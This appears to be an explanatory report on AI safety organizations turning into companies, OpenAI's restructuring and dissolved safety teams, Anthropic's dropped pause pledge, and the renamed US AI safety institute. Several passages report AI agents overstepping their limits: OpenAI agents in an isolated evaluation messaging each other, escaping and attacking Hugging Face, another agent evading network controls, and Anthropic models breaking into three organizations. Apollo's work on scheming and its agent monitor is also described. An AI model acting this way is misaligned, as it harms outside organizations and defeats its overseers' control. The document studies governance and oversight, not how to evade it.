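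In a public question session in August 2022, someone challenged the safety of Elicit, asking Ought why an AI that could plan its way through vague, complicated problems was not exactly the thing to fear. Ought answered that it was building its system from smaller models whose work people could check. The questioner objected that the small models might have bad aims too. Ought thought they would be easier to align than one large model, but accepted that nobody would entirely avoid training whole systems. The dispute was partly about whether Elicit would remain an example of a safer design, which would depend on who controlled it.

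At the time of that session, about 10,000 people used Elicit each month, and Ought was experimenting with asking them for donations. By September 2023, according to Elicit, it had more than 200,000 monthly users. Growing twentyfold in about a year is expensive, and a foundation that funds alignment research may not want to pay for biologists' literature searches.

Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose stated in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. Elicit bought Ought's intellectual property, hired most of its staff and raised $9 million. Ought received a stake in the company.

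A sale like this needs care because a charity is selling its most valuable property to a company that will employ its own staff. Those staff would gain from a low price, and donors would not find out for years, if ever. Ought left the decision to three board members with no interest in the company: Christiano, the researcher Owain Evans, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had caused trouble at the Future of Humanity Institute. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. These precautions make it less likely that anyone cheated the charity, but a valuer can only guess what a young AI product is worth.

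The board said the company would share Ought's mission, which it described as making sure that progress in AI helps people reach good answers to difficult questions. Ought had earlier argued that its work could also help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that learn to game their training. The board's announcement doesn't mention this, though it is only a few paragraphs long. It also doesn't address a doubt that an Ought staff member expressed in 2022. The staff member wrote that users and alignment research already pulled the team in different directions, and that it would probably be harder to make good choices between them in a for-profit company.

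The result for Ought was close to a closure. The board expected to do very little for the next few years and said that Ought might resume its activities if Elicit made a profit for its investors. Others could continue the unfinished research, but nobody had taken responsibility for making sure that happened. Ought had named people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in factored cognition, and anyone could reuse Ergo's code.

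### Conjecture's agendas, products and campaigns

Conjecture had investors from the beginning. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it in London in late 2021, and many of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and released large language models. The founders thought a company could raise money quickly while leaving them free to expand alignment research. In 2022 Conjecture raised about $10 million, mostly from investors including Sam Bankman-Fried, and grew from four people to at least 22.

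Most of what outsiders know about Conjecture's first years comes from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which is hostile. Conjecture called a draft "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said much of the material was out of date and came from confidential documents it had shared in August 2022 with Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and about 15 people who helped direct its grants. That is a serious complaint about how the writers got their information, but it doesn't refute most of the factual claims, several of which are based on Conjecture's own posts.

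Conjecture's first research agenda lasted from March to November 2022 and combined interpretability with more philosophical work on alignment. Its best-received essay, published by two people under the pseudonym janus, described language models as simulators that can imitate many characters. Conjecture admitted in a retrospective that it had put too much into this essay, which experienced researchers had not found very helpful. Anonymous critics of Conjecture thought its research was generally weak, with bold claims based on little evidence.

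Conjecture's new agenda was cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI systems with limited abilities that think in humanlike steps. It resembles Ought's idea of supervising the process. Conjecture kept the details secret, so outsiders could hardly judge whether it was better than the old agenda. The researchers who wrote the simulators essay left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, left after the change.

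Conjecture's criticism of its own early work suggests that disappointing results were one reason for the new agenda. Money was probably another reason for what the company did next. It had tried to raise a large round for alignment research from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, but largely failed. The collapse of FTX, in the same month that the new agenda began, took away one of Conjecture's backers and left many others in that community poorer or more cautious. Conjecture then focused on ordinary venture capital, and the critics estimated that about a third of the team was soon working on products. The first product, Verbalize, was released in early 2023 and turned speech into text. Several other companies already sold similar products, and it is hard to see how Verbalize would make advanced AI safer except by funding research.

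Later products had more to do with the research. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertised a programming tool that let users review every step an AI took, and called it the foundation of cognitive emulation. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) was still setting out plans for such software at the end of that year.

In March 2023 Leahy also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and later that year he worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that wanted governments to impose a pause. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its American director. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* campaign calls for a ban on developing such systems. It is unclear whether Conjecture has closed as a legal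 company or what will happen to its software.

Leahy's path from technical work to asking governments to halt advanced AI development looks much like MIRI's. MIRI made that change as an organization, but Conjecture's investors had paid for a software business and would have had little reason to fund a campaign against much of their own industry.

### Was it the results or the money?

Organizations rarely say that they changed direction because they needed money. One way to judge the reasons is to ask whether each change would still have happened if the organization had had several years of unrestricted funding, and then whether it would have happened if the research had gone much better. The answers below are guesses, some based on little evidence.

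| Change | With ample unrestricted funding | With much better research results |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood ends its adversarial training project | Would still have happened | Probably would not have happened |
| ARC separates its evaluation team | Probably would still have happened | Probably would still have happened |
| Researchers leave Epoch for Mechanize | Probably would still have happened | Probably would still have happened |
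| Ought builds Elicit | Probably would still have happened | Might not have happened |
| Ought turns Elicit into a company | Might not have happened | Would probably still have happened |
| Conjecture takes up cognitive emulation | Probably would still have happened | Might not have happened |
| Conjecture turns to products | Would probably have happened on a smaller scale | Unclear |

Ought appears twice because it made two decisions for different reasons. It built a product because it had not learned enough from its early experiments. The second decision came after the product became too popular for a charity to support easily. Money doesn't explain the whole change, which began with a research problem.

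The last row is unclear because research results and funding affect each other. If Conjecture's first year of research had impressed people, sympathetic funders might have paid for a second, and the company would have had less need for revenue from a transcription service. A funding crisis can therefore be a delayed result of research that didn't impress funders. It can also be bad luck, as it was for groups that were doing good work on FTX grants when FTX collapsed.

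### Apollo Research and Luthien

The most important recent conversion was that of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its users. Neither poor results nor a lack of money explains the change. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and that safety work needed to be much larger. It also expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it.

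Apollo copied some of Ought's precautions. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount. It planned for the nonprofit to spend its remaining money on related work. Apollo says it had told foundations that it might become a company and had discussed this publicly since its launch in 2023. Donors who gave after that had some warning, so the change was more open than most.

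Apollo also created "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. One of the board's three seats is reserved for a mission director, and two will be if the board grows to six, so mission directors will hold a third of the votes either way. They can object and they can resign in public, but they cannot block a decision they think is harmful if it needs only a simple majority and the other directors support it. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

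Apollo set up a separate product team and raised money for it from investors. The team's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code and tries to catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage. Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. It also evaluates frontier AI companies' models, so it may end up testing its own customers. Apollo has published a policy on conflicts of interest, but the policy will help only if staff are willing to lose a sale over it.

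So far the research has continued. In late September 2026, Apollo Research published several pieces arguing that outside evaluators need the same access as a company's employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face. AI companies may not welcome that demand, so it is a small sign of independence. Nine months is too short for commercial pressure to have shown its full effect, especially while Apollo has new investors' money.

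Luthien, a much smaller group, also announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. It had joined a start-up programme, running from January to April 2026, that accepted only for-profit organizations. Funders' procedures were another reason for the change. Luthien complained that grants came more slowly than the market was moving, and it was still waiting for the American tax authority to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts.

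### What product revenue does to research

Paying customers want a product that works by a certain date. Luthien gave the rapid spread of coding agents as a reason to ship products as soon as possible, which was right commercially. A researcher who doesn't know whether an experiment will take three months or two years can't compete with that demand. The organization can postpone the experiment each time a customer reports a fault, without ever canceling it, and eventually the researcher stops proposing experiments like it.

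Ought's staff noticed a related problem while Ought was still a charity. Sometimes the researchers learned nothing about alignment from building the feature that users most wanted, and sometimes the best way to fix a product was to use a bigger model. A team working on how to supervise small, understandable steps would then be improving its product by relying on something less understandable.

Hiring changes the organization more slowly. Say a group of 12 researchers becomes a company and hires 40 more people, 30 for the product and 10 for research. Researchers now make up 42% of the staff, down from 100%, even though their number has almost doubled to 22 and the chief executive can truthfully say that the company is investing more in research than ever. Most meetings are about the product, most managers were promoted from product teams, and if revenue falls, the company can cut the research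 team without customers missing it.

The third difficulty is publishing. Conjecture's anonymous critics argued that a competitor could easily copy any promising product it found, and might build a better version with more powerful models. Conjecture would then have to train powerful models itself, and so join the race it wanted to slow down, or pay its rivals for theirs. A company that expects this has a reason to keep its methods secret. Conjecture already restricted what it published because it feared that some research could help people build dangerous AI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping secrets for safety or for commercial reasons, and after a few years its staff may not be able to either.

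Defenders of revenue can reply that grants have the same faults, since foundations also have deadlines and favourite subjects. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, an organization with a hundred customers is freer than one with a single donor. But that freedom depends on the number of customers. A company that sells safety tools to three AI developers is hardly freer than a charity with three donors, and it also has investors to satisfy. According to Conjecture's critics, venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, although the founders kept most of the votes.

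Revenue also tests whether the work is useful to anyone. Safety researchers can spend years on a theory that nobody applies, and they and their funders may not find out. Ought agreed that people's willingness to keep paying is one of the best signs that a tool has value, and Elicit's users gave Ought the realistic tasks that its laboratory experiments had lacked. This seems to be the stronger part of the reply, at least for research meant to produce tools.

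Still, a company will buy a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting its files, because the company would bear that loss. It has much less reason to pay for preventing a disaster that would harm everyone, including its competitors. Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions should also work on much more capable systems. That may be true of Watcher, but sales figures can't show it, because no customer has such a system to try it on. To show it, Apollo would have to build models that try to evade its monitor and publish the cases in which they succeed, which a sales team would probably not want.

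## What happens to safety missions and safety teams inside AI companies?

Since 2024 OpenAI has disbanded at least three teams that worked on safety or on its mission, and it has changed from a charity into a business that a charity controls. The charity's mission still has legal force in the company's safety decisions because two state attorneys general insisted on it, but outsiders can see very few decisions that the mission has changed. The strongest evidence that OpenAI actually cut safety work concerns the Superalignment team, which it dissolved in May 2024. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, openly withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Both companies nevertheless paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' computers.

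### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no owners. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it wrote that it planned no role in developing commercial products and intended to make its research freely available, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models required. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. OpenAI capped Microsoft's profit at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million a year later, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

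OpenAI's nonprofit board still had authority over the whole enterprise, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. The board had the legal power to overrule him, but using it risked the collapse of the company. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* dates the company's effort to restructure from this episode.

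Investors also pressed for a new structure, providing $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened one. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Jennings had standing because Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, in this case all of humanity. After both officials intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring in October 2025.

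| Period | Legal form | Who could overrule the chief executive | Position of investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | None; donors had no vote |
| 2019–2025 | Nonprofit controlling a subsidiary with capped profits | The nonprofit's board | Microsoft had no board seat, but could withhold further money |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (the OpenAI Foundation), which owns about a quarter of it | The company's board, the foundation's board and, on safety, a committee of the foundation | Uncapped profits, but no power to appoint directors |

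### What the attorneys general secured

California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the conditions on which Bonta agreed not to object. These matter most for safety:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
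- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair and at least one other foundation director may not sit on the company's board.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or gives up its right to appoint directors.
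- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The rule about ignoring shareholders is stronger than ordinary law, which normally lets directors of a public benefit corporation decide how much weight to give the public purpose. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organize opposition to the restructuring, called this rule and the committee's powers "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the campaign he worked with, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan.

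The conditions also have gaps. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what counts as a decision about safety. Halting a dangerous model surely does, but a decision to hire fifty sales staff and no one to monitor the models could be treated as an ordinary budget decision. The foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The 21 days would give the attorney general time to go to court, but he has no veto. The memorandum gives the foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word for removing them, so other shareholders may also have the power to remove directors.

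### Does the foundation control the company?

The main difficulty is that mostly the same people run both bodies. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, counts eleven directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. If all eleven vote, overruling the company takes six votes, so the two directors who are not on the company's board would need at least four of the others to vote against a board they also sit on.

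Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A little evidence has since emerged. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee stepped in. Those details matter because two short delays over missing paperwork would be much weaker evidence of control than two refusals to release a model that the sales team wanted immediately.

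The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI's agents, which the company was supposed to be testing in isolation, had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company did not run its monitoring of the agents' reasoning on these evaluations. These were all decisions about safety, so the law required the directors to consider only the mission if they knew about them, though they may well not have known. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

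Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee of part-time directors has its own staff. The memorandum obliges the company to give the foundation whatever people and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore probably get staff by asking. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organization. The safety researchers do work at the company, but his description of the foundation is strange because it is supposed to be able to overrule them.

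OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 omitted "safely", which critics have emphasized, but the omission is weak evidence of mission drift. The 2016 application had not used the word in its statement of the goal either, and the attorneys general bound OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax return. OpenAI told TRT World that its mission has remained constant while its methods have changed with the technology. The mission's wording has remained nearly constant, but a charity that planned no commercial products now controls one of the world's largest sellers of them, and some of its staff and investors have become very rich as a result.

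### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which was promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Sutskever said little about his reasons. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He added that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Futurism reported. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

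OpenAI's promise of 20% was less generous than it sounds because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and later had 400, the 20 units it owed the team would be only 5% of the total. The promise was also hard to check because OpenAI had not said how much the team would get in any one year. It could deliver almost nothing for ten months and still claim that it intended to keep its word.

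Leike's account is persuasive because it is specific and he was in a position to know. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards, which gave him some interest in OpenAI's reputation, but Fortune also reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received what the company promised. OpenAI could have responded by publishing the figures. If Leike was right, the cut happened before the reorganization made it visible.

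### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people. In October 2024 the team's head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the team would end. He wanted more freedom to publish, more independence, and time for problems that affect the whole industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he also called the post "essentially my dream job", and Quartz reported no complaint from him about resources. The team's economists moved under the company's chief economist, and the others went to various teams. OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision.

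This looks more like the loss of a leader whom nobody replaced than a deliberate attack on the work, but it may still have amounted to a cut. People in most meetings don't want to hear that the company is not ready, and someone whose job is to say so will probably say it more often than an economist in another department.

OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up the team early in 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August. The company called the change a routine reorganization and said the staff would do similar work in other teams. Achiam did not accuse OpenAI of anything at the time.

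*OpenAI Report Card* counts Mission Alignment among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. But the team was seven people who explained the mission to colleagues, and counting it alongside a research group with a claim to a fifth of the company's computers makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Mission Alignment's closure is perhaps more interesting as a sign of what OpenAI thought it no longer needed while preparing to sell shares to the public.

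### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether the company's models could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July and moved its senior members into teams for particular risks. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

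The newspaper and OpenAI may be describing the same arrangement. The newspaper reported that a central team had ended, while OpenAI listed several leaders under one manager but did not name an overall head of Preparedness. There was also some disruption in safety leadership, as Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems, announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face.

It makes sense to organize safety work by type of risk, because testing a model for hacking and testing it for knowledge of viruses require different experts, and each group may learn more by sitting with the engineers who build the relevant safeguards. But each expert could judge one risk acceptable while nobody is responsible for the model as a whole. To address this, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model is too dangerous, assigns a Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards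 are sufficient.

OpenAI had promised to review that policy at least once a year but by then had not updated it since April 2025. It had also intended to write safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it had such a model, but the policy still lacked them when OpenAI classed its Astra model as critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for announcing in August that it would revise the policy, but says the revision should have come before the incident that prompted it.

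In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with laws in California and Europe. It applies mostly to models the company releases and omits the commitment to stop development when a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking this policy, which may be why the company promised less.

### Telling a reorganization from a cut

When a company breaks up a safety team, it usually says that the work continues elsewhere, and this is sometimes true. To check, an outsider would need to compare four things before and after the change, preferably a year apart.

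| Evidence | What to compare | What outsiders know about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | How many people spend most of their time on the old team's questions | The initial destinations of some staff; no later count |
| Computing power | How much the researchers used, and who approves their requests | The promise of 2023 and Leike's complaint; no official figures |
| Authority over releases | Whether someone who doesn't answer for sales can delay a model, and has done so | Two formal delays, for reasons that OpenAI has not given |
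| Publications | Papers and test results, especially ones that embarrass the company | Anyone can count them, but not the work that stays private |

Headcount is the easiest of these measures to report and to misread. A company might dissolve a team of 30 and place its members in three product groups. A year later, 28 of them might still describe their work as safety, but they would need a product manager's permission to run a large experiment and would no longer attend the meeting that approves releases. The company could truthfully report that it kept almost everyone, even though the group had lost most of its ability to slow anything down.

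Authority over releases is probably the best test for a team that judges models, while computing power matters more for a team doing research. Publications are a late signal for both. A paper may appear many months after the experiments, so a team that closed in May can seem productive until the following spring. Publications can also fall for innocent reasons. At Google DeepMind, the researcher Rishub Jain and his colleagues found in 2024 that people and AI together were only modestly better than AI alone at spotting models' vulnerabilities. The researchers disagreed about the result, some lost interest, and Jain left the team. He later raised $6.5 million for a nonprofit to continue the work, according to NDTV Profit. An outsider who saw only that the papers had stopped might have wrongly suspected commercial pressure.

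Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, OpenAI has not shown that the work of its dissolved teams continued, and its critics have not shown that most of it stopped, except perhaps at Superalignment. Only OpenAI could easily settle the question.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

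In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A complete rewrite of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company replaced the promise with published roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks.

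Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would do little good, and might do harm, if less careful developers continued and set the pace. The company that paused would also lose influence and access to the most powerful models, which its safety researchers need. On this view, the old promise was a strategic mistake. Anthropic had made it hoping that competitors and governments would adopt similar rules, and they mostly had not.

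Critics thought Anthropic had given up the main thing that distinguished it from its rivals. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". A promise to stop is most valuable in a close race, when a company will be most tempted to release something unsafe, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. If two leading companies both adopt this rule and neither is clearly ahead, neither will have to pause, even if both believe the next model is dangerous.

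Both arguments seem right. Anthropic may be correct that stopping alone would not make the world safer. But the old promise also gave employees, customers and legislators something definite to hold the company to. If Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure, honestly refusing to make it would have been better. Still, many people had taken the promise seriously when deciding where to work or whom to trust, and Anthropic had benefited from that.

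Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, so this was not mission drift. Whether it was a pivot depends on whether the new policy serves the same mission. Anthropic gained from the change. Its annualized revenue reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, and a pause in that period would have been very expensive. That financial incentive is a reason to want better evidence than the company's own explanation, although anyone could check that competitors had refused to make the same promise.

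### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it announced an unusual body to protect its purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose few trustees own no stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that has no financial value but lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until the trustees could choose a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first trustees before he went to work for the US government, so he has now helped oversee both companies.

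The trust avoids OpenAI's problem of two boards with nearly the same members. Its trustees do not run the business and would not lose money if a release were late. But they act mainly by choosing directors, and they cannot halt a particular model as OpenAI's committee can. If a dangerous release were a week away, they could replace or persuade directors, but both take time. The directors they elect owe duties to shareholders as well as to the public purpose.

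According to Anthropic, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. But it also means the trustees are independent only as long as the largest investors and founders tolerate it, so a trustee might avoid the kind of confrontation the trust was created for.

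Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation. She argues that despite their different structures, all three choose money when it conflicts with their mission. Her argument is somewhat persuasive, because companies that spend billions on computers have to satisfy whoever supplies the money. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But her claim would be hard to refute even if it were wrong, since a company that acts on its mission at some financial cost can nearly always find a commercial reason for it afterwards.

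Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation, so people who object have little recourse within the company. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, became chairman and handed leadership to Koray Kavukcuoglu, which led some to wonder whether the laboratory would become more commercial. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's work for the Pentagon. He said the company had broken its ethical commitments by licensing its technology without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google replied that keeping users safe remained its top priority, which did not address the point about weapons.

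### The pauses and lawsuits of 2026

Safety still seems to matter to these companies, because they would otherwise be unlikely to stop training their best models. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and a preliminary finding that Astra might have critical abilities in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some training and testing, and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. It paused more work in September after an agent got around its network controls. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

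These delays were expensive, particularly for OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported in June that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's. The pauses are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the drift argument, which holds that product schedules always take priority. They are weaker evidence that the mission caused them, because every pause at OpenAI followed an incident, and a company that regulators are investigating has ordinary legal reasons to be careful. It would help to know whether the foundation's committee ordered any of the pauses or only heard about them.

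OpenAI appointed Christiano to the foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September, meeting the condition about a second independent director six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suspects that the appointment was a public relations move, and the timing fits. But a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone more reassuring. In the statement announcing that he was joining, Christiano estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

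State attorneys general have become less patient with OpenAI, and on 14 October eight states sued the company over the safety of ChatGPT. Arizona argued that commercial priorities had led the company away from its public-interest mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI pointed to its protections for younger users and said it would keep improving them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, a little over a year after Attorney General Rob Bonta had agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had investigated openly and strengthened its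 safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company as defendants, but relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than the 2025 agreement. Attorney General Bonta may have thought those claims easier to prove. The case could still reveal what the foundation's committee did in the weeks before the attack, because the state can demand documents that OpenAI has not published.

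Outside researchers may see some of the same things sooner. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day of California's suit, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure workplace on its premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Their reports will be much more useful if those rules let them publish how many people and how much computing power OpenAI gives to safety, and when its researchers asked for a delay and did not get one.

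## How stable are government AI safety institutes?

Government AI safety institutes are easier to redirect than to close. A government can rename an institute, change its duties, hold down its budget, replace its director or stop it from publishing, while the same people may go on testing AI models. All of this has happened to the American institute since early 2025. The British institute also changed its name that year, but it kept its funding and still publishes. No law specifically protects either institute, so money and politics probably explain the difference.

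### Two new names for the American institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, after the president signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists the institute's early leaders, including Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, as head of AI safety. AI companies let the institute test their models under voluntary agreements.

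Donald Trump repealed Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025 but kept the institute. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which left out the word "safety".

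Lutnick's department also listed the center's duties, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reproduces. The center would still test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with foreign systems, look for back doors in adversaries' models, and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

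FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same". That was probably true of the daily work, since a chemist who tested models for weapons knowledge in May could do the same in July. But the duty to oppose foreign regulation was a different kind of job, because an institute that argues abroad for lighter rules has a reason to want American models to look safe. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also lead the center to pay less attention to dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

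The center's shift is best described as an open change of mission. Lutnick announced it and gave his reasons, so it was not mission drift. It went further than a pivot because promoting American industry became part of the center's purpose.

The second renaming matters less. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order covered the whole executive branch, so the new name isn't evidence of a plan for the center. But it may confuse people, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that is better than humans at everything.

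### A budget of $10 million

The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Biden was president throughout the first of those years, so the small budget did not begin with Trump's doubts about AI safety. A flat budget can still weaken an institute. Prices rose, AI models became much more capable, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. In 2025, GovAI alone spent more than the center's allocation.

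Hardly anyone in Washington defends the figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the center could use more money and that the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. His bill would provide $20 million. He proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

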